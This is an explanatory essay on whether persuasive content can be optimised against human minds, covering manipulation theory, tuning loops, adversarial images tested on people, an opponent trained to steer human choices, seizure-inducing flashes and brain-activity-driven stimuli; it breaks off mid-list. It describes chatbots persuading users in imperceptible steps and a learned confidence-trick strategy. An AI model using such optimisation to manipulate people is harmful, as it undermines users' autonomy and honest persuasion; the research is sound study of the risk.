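# Persuasion as an attack on human cognition: whether content can be optimised against people, and whether to regulate it

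## What it would mean for persuasion to be an attack

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Preachers, advertisers, lawyers and parents all do it, and they have mostly learned it slowly, by trial and error. Software makes the learning much faster. A website can show thousands of visitors different versions of a message, record what each visitor does and keep the version that works, and language models can now write the versions too. Some researchers fear that content tuned in this way will come to work on people roughly as an exploit works on a computer, producing a result without the person's considered approval. Others think the effects measured so far are too modest to support that conclusion. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about vocabulary, because the word "attack" comes from computer security and fits a mind only loosely.

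### The attack surface of a mind

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system, or take data out. For a web server, those points include the login form and the open network ports. For a person, they are the eyes and ears, which content reaches through the inbox, the video feed, the song in the shop and the chat window. All three parts of the definition apply to people. Content goes in, it affects belief or behaviour, and the person's clicks, pauses and replies come out as data, without which nobody could tune the content.

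Security writers have long thought along these lines. Schneier (2000), in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, borrowed a scheme from the military analyst Martin Libicki that sorts attacks into physical ones (on wires and machines), syntactic ones (on the logic of software) and semantic ones, which target the way people assign meaning to content. His main case was a forged email that appeared to come from the company Emulex. A press-release service published it without checking, news sites repeated it, and the share price fell 61 percent before the hoax was exposed. The email was a single lie, with no tuning, told to people who did not verify it, so a "semantic attack" in Schneier's sense includes ordinary fraud. The phrase "human attack surface" has since appeared in work on AI, for instance in *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), a study of how to train people against AI-assisted deception.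 In one of its scenarios, a researcher gets an email from a supposed colleague about new findings in the field, and the deception depends on the habit of trusting whatever several sources confirm.

Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, has pointed out that the analogy has a basic limit because human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function. An engineer can compare a hacked server with its specification and see that it did something it should not have done, but there is no specification for a voter who changes her mind after a conversation. Ginis adds that cyberattacks eventually come to light, whereas people whose beliefs have shifted may not notice, and if they do, they tend to construct a justification afterwards. Calling content an attack therefore requires an account of which kinds of influence are illegitimate.

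### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The distinction depends on the process, not the outcome. Rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome, as when someone takes sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. On this account, manipulation does some harm even when the outcome is good.

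The philosophy paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. The telltale sign is that people feel played when they find out. The paper reserves "persuasion" for offering reasons. Using the word for both is more convenient when discussing optimised content, because often nobody knows whether it works through reasons or manipulation.

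The hidden-influence view does not fit some everyday cases well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are rather hard to overlook, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed. That may be true of a sly colleague, but it is less convincing for the encyclopedia's example of a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone.

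Both accounts have difficulty with a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate. The surgeon could have said that 10% of patients die, and some evidence suggests that fewer patients would then agree to the operation. The statement looks like rational persuasion because it is true and relevant. But it also looks like manipulation, because it gets more consent than its exact equivalent only through a bias that the patient probably does not notice. The surgeon has an excuse, since the figure has to take one form or the other, and even giving both means choosing which comes first. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

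Suppose software tries both phrasings on a few thousand patients and keeps the one that gets more signatures. Nobody picked the phrasing because it exploits a bias, and perhaps nobody knows that it does. Any intention to manipulate must lie with whoever made signatures the target, and that person may have meant no harm. El-Sayed and colleagues base their definition on an output's likely effect on the listener's decision-making instead, which makes it the easier one to apply to an automated system. The surgeon's sentence still falls on both sides of their distinction, which they concede is hard to sustain in practice.

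Scholars also disagree about what the victim loses. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation threatens a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that manipulation can leave autonomy fully intact, and that anyone who claims a particular technology reduces autonomy needs to show this by experiment.

### How tuning works

Whatever the moral status of the result, the process that produces tuned content has the same few parts each time:

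1. A source of candidate content: a copywriter, an archive of existing posts, an image generator, a language model.
2. A measured response from people. The quantity that the tuner tries to raise is the objective. It might be clicks, donations, or a shift in stated belief.
3. Optionally, a surrogate, meaning a model that predicts how people will respond and stands in for them while the tuning goes on.
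4. A rule for choosing the next candidate, such as "keep the best" or "make small variations on the two leaders".

In symbols, the tuner looks for

x̂ = arg max over x ∈ X of E[ J(x, p) | A ]

where X is the pool of possible content, p is a person in the audience, J(x, p) is the value of the objective when that person meets content x, and A is everything the tuner knows about the audience. In words: find the content that maximises the expected objective, given what one knows of the people who will see it.

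A charity has ten slogans for its donation page, and these are X. It shows each slogan to 1,000 randomly chosen visitors. The objective is the share of visitors who give, which the charity measures directly, without a surrogate. The choosing rule is to keep the slogan with the highest share.

Even in this small case, the charity could mistake chance for improvement. Suppose all ten slogans are equally good and 2% of visitors give whichever one they see. With 1,000 visitors per slogan, the measured rates will typically differ from 2% by about 0.44 percentage points by chance, and the highest of the ten will average about 2.7%. The charity would wrongly conclude that tuning had raised donations by a third. It can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new visitors, against a slogan picked at random from the ten.

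The charity could go further by training a surrogate model on its 10,000 recorded responses and using it to score 100,000 new slogans. This would avoid questioning people about each one, which is slow, bores them, and slightly changes how they respond the next time. But a surrogate trained on only ten slogans will be badly wrong about many of the 100,000, and searching for the highest score tends to select slogans that it overrates. The charity would still have to test the top-scoring slogans on real visitors to find out which ones work.

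A second extension is to repeat the cycle in a closed loop, where each measured response helps to choose or make the next piece of content. The charity's single round of testing would become a closed loop if the charity dropped the worst-performing versions each evening, wrote variations on the best ones and put those up the next morning. A social media feed that picks the next video by how long the user watched the last one repeats the cycle in seconds.

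The term A matters as much as the loop. If the charity knows only that its visitors are adults, it gets one slogan for everybody. If it has years of data on one visitor, the best x for her may differ from the best x for her neighbour. Susser and colleagues give an example of what A might contain. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "stupid". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

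A chatbot combines these things. It generates the candidates and gets a response at every turn, and the conversation adds to A. El-Sayed and colleagues think this creates a new kind of risk, partly because a system can adjust its approach to the user's replies in real time, and partly because a long exchange allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. They add that no human reviews most of these conversations.

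The formula has no term for truth or for reasons. The search finds whatever content raises the objective most, whether that is accurate facts or a frightening half-truth. Tuning can therefore produce either rational persuasion or manipulation, and one has to look at the content to know which.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that content can be optimised against human minds can mean two things, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

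The weak claim is that tuned content works somewhat better than untuned content. To support it, researchers need a randomised comparison on people who played no part in the tuning. The untuned content should be made with reasonable care, because nearly anything beats a slogan that nobody worked on. The study should also measure the outcome the tuner cares about, since a slogan that gets clicks may get no donations.

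The strong claim is that some content would override the judgement of almost anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covers catastrophic risks from the company's models, graded persuasive ability in four levels. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "Medium" one matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper. A "High" model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". A "Critical" model could produce content strong enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. Only the "Critical" level matches the strong claim, since even a politician who transforms a country leaves millions of people unmoved. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative at the time, and later moved persuasion out of the framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

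Average effects, however solid, cannot establish the strong claim. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attitudes moved by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in what is probably the largest public study of political conversations with chatbots. That average could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the other nine did not move. Neither result would show that content can override almost anyone's judgement. To support the strong claim, a study would have to count individuals and find that nearly all of them moved, against their own interest or a settled conviction, after being warned and while trying to resist. An experimenter could give each participant money to keep if they hold out, and count how many give it up.

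The strong claim is harder to refute because it is only that such content exists somewhere in X, and no number of failed attempts can rule that out. But if the effects stopped growing as more data and computing power went into the tuning, the irresistible message would look less likely. History also gives some grounds for doubt. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote of the consumer as a man assailed by demons, and subliminal advertising was once feared too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts have almost certainly exaggerated its power wildly. But those older techniques mostly aimed one fixed message at a crowd, so their failure is only indirect evidence about a closed loop around a single person.

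Persuasion may cause trouble even if only the weak claim is true. OpenAI's framework noted that models could make all content up to their level of ability almost free to produce, and compared the "Medium" level to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A small effect on each of ten million people can decide a close election without overpowering anyone's judgement.

### Where the worry comes from

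In a short talk in December 2023, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) clearly described the fear of something much stronger. He described his habit of scrolling through Twitter for two hours at a stretch and then wondering what he had just done. A crude algorithm had held him there just by rearranging other people's posts. If a system could generate video, audio and text live, and use his online history to target his particular brain, he said, "I wouldn't stand a chance". He expected that he would end up addicted, or outraged, or buying whatever brand of soda it told him to.

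In the terms above, he was describing a closed loop in which X is anything that a screen and a speaker can produce and A is the record of one person's life online. His essay *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (September 2023) illustrates this with thought experiments. In one, he asks the reader to recall the breathless attraction people sometimes feel on meeting a stranger, and then to imagine that every website opens with someone who makes that particular reader feel it and who recommends Coca-Cola. He predicted that the effects would be "much, much more powerful and qualitatively different" compared with present online manipulation.

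The two hours on Twitter are decent evidence that a simple loop can hold a person's attention longer than he would like. They are little evidence about belief, because people can scroll for hours without changing their opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein asserts the step from holding attention to controlling opinion more than he argues for it. His essay also gives a reason for doubt, in a passage on a different risk. Pursuing a proxy goal very efficiently overfits to the proxy, and often makes results on the true goal much worse. A surrogate for someone's brain is also a proxy, so content optimised too hard against it may work less well on the person. To his credit, he asked for a measurement that would help to settle the matter, which is how the ability to influence a person grows with the size of the model, the computing power used to train it and the data it has on that person.

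His other argument came from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an optimiser has altered, usually slightly, so that a system misjudges them. In the talk he showed a picture of a bear that had been changed slightly to make an image classifier take it for a truck. He offered this as a sign that extraordinarily precise control of a neural system is possible. He raised the objection that humans are not artificial neural networks, then described an experiment in which he and his collaborators had tested such images on people.

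## How far adversarial examples carry over to people

Sohl-Dickstein co-authored two papers, from 2018 and 2023, that tested adversarial images on people. Other laboratories have tried altered pictures, speech and simple games. The effects range from a bias that participants could not feel to most viewers no longer calling a picture by its original name. All this work borrows from methods engineers developed to attack software, but the most powerful part of those methods has no equivalent for a brain.

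### Making an adversarial image

An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture, 150,528 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a probability for each category it covers. To turn a bear into a "truck", the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that makes "truck" as probable as possible while keeping the change below a size limit ε:

δ* = arg min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(truck | x + δ)

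The quantity −log P is the classifier's error, measured against the answer the attacker wants. It is zero when the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The size ‖δ‖ can be either the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean distance between the old picture and the new one. Under the first definition, ε = 2 allows each value to move by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

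The attacker has the network's internal weights, so one calculation gives the gradient, a list showing how the error would respond to a slight rise in each of the 150,528 values. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the error, trims the total change back to the limit, and repeats:

δ ← trim( δ − η · ∇δ [ −log P(truck | x + δ) ] )

Here η is the size of the step. Each change can be too small to see, but the changes all push in the same direction and their effects add up.

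This cannot be done to a person, because nobody has a list of the brain's connection strengths from which to calculate a gradient, and no instrument can measure how changing each pixel would affect someone's inclination to answer "truck". Attackers face the same difficulty with commercial software whose inner workings they cannot see, and they have two ways round it.

Attackers can send a system many queries and keep whatever changes its output. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures this way, with classifiers as the targets. Each round of their search tried 22 candidates and shifted the next round towards the better ones. With up to 500 rounds, finding one picture could take 11,000 tries. A person who judged one picture every three seconds would need more than nine hours to see that many, and would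 give only a choice each time, whereas a classifier gives an exact probability.

The other way is transfer. A picture optimised against one network often fools a second network with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore tune a picture using gradients from their own network, called a surrogate, and then use it against another. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) examined whether transfer extends to human viewers.

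### Small changes and small biases

Elsayed and colleagues took several steps to make their altered pictures more likely to fool people. They optimised each picture against ten networks at once, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. They also showed each picture to their 38 participants for only about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". In most conditions the alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is visible as noise but generally too little to change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture.

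Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the experimenters also tested the same noise upside down, which disturbs the picture just as much but no longer fits it. People made clearly more mistakes with the fitted noise than with the flipped noise when telling cats from dogs and broccoli from cabbage. For spiders and snakes the result was borderline. In another condition, with slightly larger alterations of up to 40 steps, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might have to say whether a picture showed a cat or a dog when it was really an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, although this bias was significant only in their quicker answers.

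In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the first effect. In their opening experiment, which appears to use data from the same 38 people, the error rate rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points. When they removed the time limit for 50 new participants telling cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the fitted noise and 8.9% with flipped noise. They concede that some of this may come from noise that happens to cover the parts of the picture that matter.

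Their main experiments avoid that problem. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. Both might show the same omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". On some trials participants had to choose which looked more like a cat, and on others which of the same pair looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted, whereas someone who simply preferred the sharper or noisier version would have chosen the same picture both times.

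In this experiment, which had 389 participants, even alterations of at most 2 steps out of 255 had a measurable effect. At that size, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the alteration and averaged about 6 percentage points above guessing over the whole range, up to 16 steps.

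*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a plain-language account of the work, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They could still see clearly that both pictures showed an omelette. When the experimenters showed single pictures and asked for the category, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The alteration sways choices that the visible content leaves open, but it usually doesn't override content that points to an answer.

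Any effect is still surprising, given how differently brains and classifiers work. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two kinds of network, one loosely inspired by the visual cortex and one adapted from language processing. Pictures made with either kind biased people as predicted, so a resemblance to the brain's wiring cannot be the main reason. More likely, networks and people both pick up on fine statistical regularities in natural images. If so, the noise contains faint but real information about cats, and a viewer who leans towards the catlike omelette is responding to that information.

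### Larger shifts from robust networks

Engineers can make a network harder to fool by generating adversarial images during training and teaching it to label them correctly. An optimiser can still fool such a "robust" network, but the alterations then tend to look like something a person can recognise.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks as surrogates and got far larger effects. They recruited 119 people online, showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to pick one of nine kinds of animal. When the optimiser pushed a picture away from its original category, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When it pushed towards a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Alterations of the same size made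 with ordinary networks had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same limit.

The alterations were also much larger than 2 steps. Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30 in geometric distance, where two unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 30 would shift every value by roughly 20 steps out of 255, and an optimiser can concentrate the change where it has the most effect.

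These viewers may not have made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their own altered pictures had fooled viewers or now showed something different, and answered that unhurried viewers still saw the original. But the effect that Gaziv and colleagues found hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, and a person who looks for most of a second and reports a dog may well be right that the picture now looks like a dog. The small size of the change needed is a striking fact about vision, but changing what a picture looks like does not disable the viewer's judgement, any more than a cartoonist does by turning a face into a pig with a few strokes.

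Reznik and colleagues used the repeated-query search described above to test whether robust networks are good general models of human vision, as the success of these pictures might suggest. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed so that one robust network called it, say, a lion while another called it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten answers per picture. Whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed, so the networks' average had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people consistently more often than the others, but all four matched them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants, by contrast, predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time.

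Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Someone using such a network as a surrogate to tune pictures would find some changes that affect people, as Gaziv and colleagues did, but also many that affect only the network.

### Guessing the machine's answer

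People can guess what a machine mistook an image for without making the same mistake themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took pictures that other researchers had made purely to mislead classifiers, such as a golden blob that a network labelled "bagel". They asked 200 people to guess the machine's label from two options, the one it had given and a random one, and people got it right 74% of the time. When the wrong option was the machine's second-ranked label ("pretzel", for the blob), 91% of participants still did better than chance. In another version, which didn't mention a machine, participants were asked "What is this?" and chose from 48 labels, and 90% of them picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

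These people may not have believed they were looking at a bagel. They may have been saying only what a blob resembles, as someone might say that a cloud looks like a camel. The same may be true of the people comparing omelettes, since anyone asked to pick the more catlike of two will use whatever slight resemblance there is. Zhou and Firestone took their results as evidence that machine errors are less alien than they look, but the results do not show that such images can deceive people.

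Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and neural networks was weak and varied widely between people and between images. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer and the method of making the images, agreement fell to near chance. This criticism applies less to the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues measured than to the small ones, because 60% against a baseline of 11% is hard to get by guessing from colour. However, an optimiser had also changed those pictures more than any of the others.

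### Mishearing ordinary speech

The best-known trick of this kind for sound, the McGurk effect, is older than adversarial examples. A film shows a mouth forming one syllable while the soundtrack plays another, and many viewers hear a third. Guan and Valiant (2019) concluded in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* that a significant fraction of words and sentences in everyday language is susceptible to the effect to some degree.

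To test whole sentences, the experimenters drew 300 at random from the novel *Little Women*, each four to eight words long, and chose 32 that they expected to work. They made two videos of each, with the same sound but different mouth movements, and asked 1,306 people online to watch a selection once and type what the speaker had said. Even people who answered correctly were less confident after the misleading videos. Because the experimenters selected the 32 sentences for likely success, the success rate among them is weak evidence about the other 268.

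The alteration is also large. It replaces the speaker's visible mouth movements, and a listener who looks away hears the original sound. In ordinary conversation, people often mishear words and ask the speaker to repeat them.

### An opponent trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to persuasion by targeting what people choose over a series of decisions. They first recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network, the surrogate, to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the opponent, to steer the surrogate towards a chosen goal. It learned by trial and error, over far more rounds than volunteers would play. Finally, they used the opponent on new people.

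In the first game, a player repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the opponent decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make the player favour one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare how well quantitative models of choice and qualitative psychological principles work for influencing people.

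The surrogate was trained on the recorded choices of 484 people. The opponent then got 157 new players to choose the target square 70% of the time. In simulations, it did this by placing rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and then go back, so the opponent put a reward there just after they had left.

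A player who ends up preferring the target square has reasoned quite well from what she saw, because that square did reward her more often. The opponent skewed her sample of the evidence, just as a newspaper can skew a careful reader's by leaving out half the news. The 70% should also be compared with what a psychologist could achieve with a handwritten schedule, rather than with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. A decent schedule could reward the target square early and leave the other square's rewards until later, when the player is likely to miss them. There is some evidence that the human data helped, though. On the surrogate for human players, the opponent trained on that surrogate achieved 76.4%, compared with 58.1% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm.

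The second game was a test of attention. Players had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The opponent controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the earlier recordings had made more mistakes, but kept them spread out so that players would not become alert again. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order, a reliable difference of about two errors.

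In the third game, which was about trust, the human player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the opponent. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the opponent decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the opponent to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once the player was investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Confidence tricksters have long used this strategy, but the program learned it in training without anyone programming it in. With 209 human players, this version earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap with 155 other players, so the method can also serve a benign objective.

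Real people were somewhat harder to steer than the surrogate in the first and third games. In the first, the opponent reached 76.4% against the surrogate and 70% against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an opponent can push a surrogate into situations its training data never covered, where it predicts people poorly. Sohl-Dickstein described this overfitting, which had little effect in these small games. A conversation about politics can go in far more directions than a game with two squares, so the training data for a surrogate would miss many more situations.

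### Flashing screens and seizures

In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing light can bypass judgement entirely and set off a seizure, however sceptical or well informed the person is. Rates of about 15 to 25 flashes per second are the most dangerous, although some people react to rates as low as 3 or as high as 60. The risk is higher when the contrast between light and dark is greater, when the flashing fills more of the visual field, and when the light is saturated red.

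On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. About 685 viewers, most of them children, went to hospital. Some had seizures, and many had headaches, nausea or dizziness. Many more people reported symptoms later, and some researchers attribute part of these complaints to anxiety after the news coverage. Photosensitive epilepsy affects roughly one person in 4,000 and is several times more common among children and teenagers, so an audience of millions will include many people at risk.

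British regulators had already set limits on flashing after a 1993 noodle advertisement triggered seizures, and Japanese broadcasters adopted similar rules in 1998. Guidance from Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, rules out more than three flashes per second if they fill more than a quarter of the screen. A flash is any pair of opposing changes in brightness of at least 20 candelas per square metre, provided the darker image is below 160. Changes to or from saturated red count at any brightness. Britain has since made it an offence to send flashing images to people with epilepsy in order to harm them.

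Regulators could write such a rule because the danger depends on physical properties of the picture, which software can check before a programme airs. Broadcasters have no comparable way to measure whether a speech is manipulative. The seizure is also a poor model of persuasion because the flashes that trigger it in susceptible viewers carry no message, so they cannot make anyone prefer a particular brand of soda.

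### From a misread picture to a changed mind

Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph so that voters found the face unusually untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question. Their results imply that an attacker could make a photograph look very slightly more like something else, such as a cat. Trustworthiness may be harder to target, because people agree less about which faces look trustworthy than about what looks like a cat.

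Even if the alteration worked, a faint impression of dishonesty would count for little with a voter who knows the politician's party and record, just as the faint impression of a cat counted for little when people could simply name the omelette. It would matter more to a voter who knew nothing else and had to choose. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on individuals can still be reliable across a population, which is how the weak claim could cause trouble. But their 52% came from people who had to answer a question when the photograph didn't contain the answer, and few voters are in quite that position.

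Differences between people limit a mass attack further. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a way to generate handwritten digits that lie on a network's boundary between two categories, such as 3 and 5. In 123,000 trials with 246 participants, people disagreed about many of these digits. The companion study *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) did the same for faces with uncertain expressions, using 1,678 pictures and 66 participants, and proposes that the boundaries between emotions differ from person to person. A face that looks angry to one viewer may look afraid to another, so a single picture tuned for everyone will fail on many of them. The same differences would help an attacker who had enough data on one person to learn that person's boundaries.

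A conviction also lasts longer than a glance at a picture. People hold it together with other beliefs, defend it in arguments, and often face social consequences for dropping it. This gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong than they have with a picture shown for 63 milliseconds, but it also gives a persuader more chances to try again. The perceptual experiments recorded immediate answers, so they cannot show which of these matters more.

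The procedure is the part of the analogy that holds up best. An attacker learns a surrogate model from people's responses, optimises against it, and tests the result on new people. Dezfouli and colleagues made this work with a few hundred players because each choice of a square directly measured the behaviour they wanted to change. Beliefs can't be measured as directly, so anyone optimising content to change them has to use some other response that correlates with them. Some neuroscientists use a response in the brain, tuning pictures to the activity of neurons they record.

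## Tuning images, video and text to brain activity

The brain responds to content before a person clicks or changes an opinion. In principle, someone tuning content could optimise it for that response, which people can't easily adjust to please an experimenter. Neuroscientists developed the tools for this mainly to learn what neurons respond to. The tools work well in monkeys and less precisely in people, and the newest ones predict a brain scan from a video file alone. So far, tests of whether the predicted activity can be used to forecast what people will do have been discouraging.

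### Images that drive single neurons

A neuron in the visual cortex fires faster for some pictures than for others. For decades, researchers looked for a neuron's favourites by trying pictures they thought might work. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, handed the search to an algorithm. They recorded from the visual cortex of awake macaques looking at pictures from a generative network, which is software that turns a list of numbers into an image. The process was a closed loop:

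1. The network turns a batch of number lists into pictures.
2. The monkey looks at each picture while an electrode records how fast the neuron fires.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the lists behind the best pictures, mixes parts of them together and adds small random changes.
4. The network draws the next batch from the new lists.

This is the same kind of repeated-query search that Reznik and colleagues ran on classifiers, with the firing rate as the objective. The evolved pictures drove neurons harder than large numbers of natural images did. A new picture's similarity to the evolved ones also helped to predict how a neuron would respond to it. A follow-up, *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), tested the method extensively on units of artificial networks, because so many trials would not have been possible on real neurons.

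Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a surrogate instead. The surrogate in such experiments is an encoding model, which predicts a brain's responses to images, according to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. Researchers show an animal the images that excite the model most and check whether real neurons fire as predicted. Bashivan and colleagues raised activity at chosen sites in V4, an area about halfway along the visual pathway, beyond the levels that natural images produce. They could also control several sites independently at once to some extent, even where those sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene, though they describe the method as not yet perfect.

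Measurements are noisy even with electrodes inside the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reuses a public set of V4 recordings from three macaques. The set covers 640 grey pictures of objects as well as synthetic pictures, and the experimenters had to show each picture between 31 and 51 times and average the responses.

Most of these neurons do not represent a single recognisable idea. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a single neuron might respond robustly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that such neurons respond to features that recur across many objects and have no everyday name. An image that makes one of them fire at a record rate therefore need not remind the monkey of anything in particular.

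### From electrodes to scanners

Healthy people do not have electrodes in their brains, so most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind neural activity, and it records one value for each small cube of tissue, called a voxel. A voxel typically holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers cannot use fMRI to target a single neuron.

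Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, reported the same basic result in people, both for natural pictures selected by an optimiser and for synthetic ones. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the researchers behind the robust-network pictures that made people misname animals, have a harder goal. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, they investigate whether altered natural images can shift the activity of target neurons deep in the brain without affecting neighbouring ones. Researchers generally attempt this by invasive means.

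Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did the equivalent with text in 2024. They scanned people reading 1,000 varied sentences and trained an encoding model, built on a GPT language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a group of mostly left-hemisphere areas that respond to both speech and writing. They then used the model to choose new sentences predicted to raise or lower that activity. When new participants read these sentences in the scanner, their activity rose or fell strongly as predicted. Activity depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. Odd sentences that a reader could still try to make sense of produced the most activity, and plain everyday ones produced little. High activity apparently meant that the language network was working harder on difficult material, which speechwriters usually want to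 spare their audience.

The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain involved in fear and other emotions, would be a more worrying target. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes encoding models of the amygdala and its subregions, and an evolutionary search for pictures that would raise the models' responses. Only a brain scan could confirm that these pictures have the same effect on people. Even then, a strong response to a campaign film could come from an opponent alarmed by the candidate or from a supporter alarmed by what the candidate describes.

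### A closed loop through the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is much cheaper than fMRI and follows the brain within milliseconds, but it locates activity poorly. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built a closed loop around it. Their system looks for

u* = arg max over u of sim( f(g(u)), y_target )

Here u is a picture and g(u) is the EEG signal it evokes. The network f reduces that signal to a vector of features, and y_target is the feature vector of the brain response the experimenters want. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This is the general tuning formula with similarity to a target response as the objective J.

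The simplest version searches a stock of 600 pictures:

1. The system starts with ten random pictures.
2. It gets an EEG response to each, from a person or from a surrogate that predicts one.
3. It extracts the features of each response and compares them with the target.
4. It updates the scores of the best pictures, giving the new result a weight of one tenth: new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × similarity.
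5. It passes part of these scores on to other pictures in the stock that look similar.
6. It converts all the scores into probabilities, draws the next pictures accordingly and returns to step 2.

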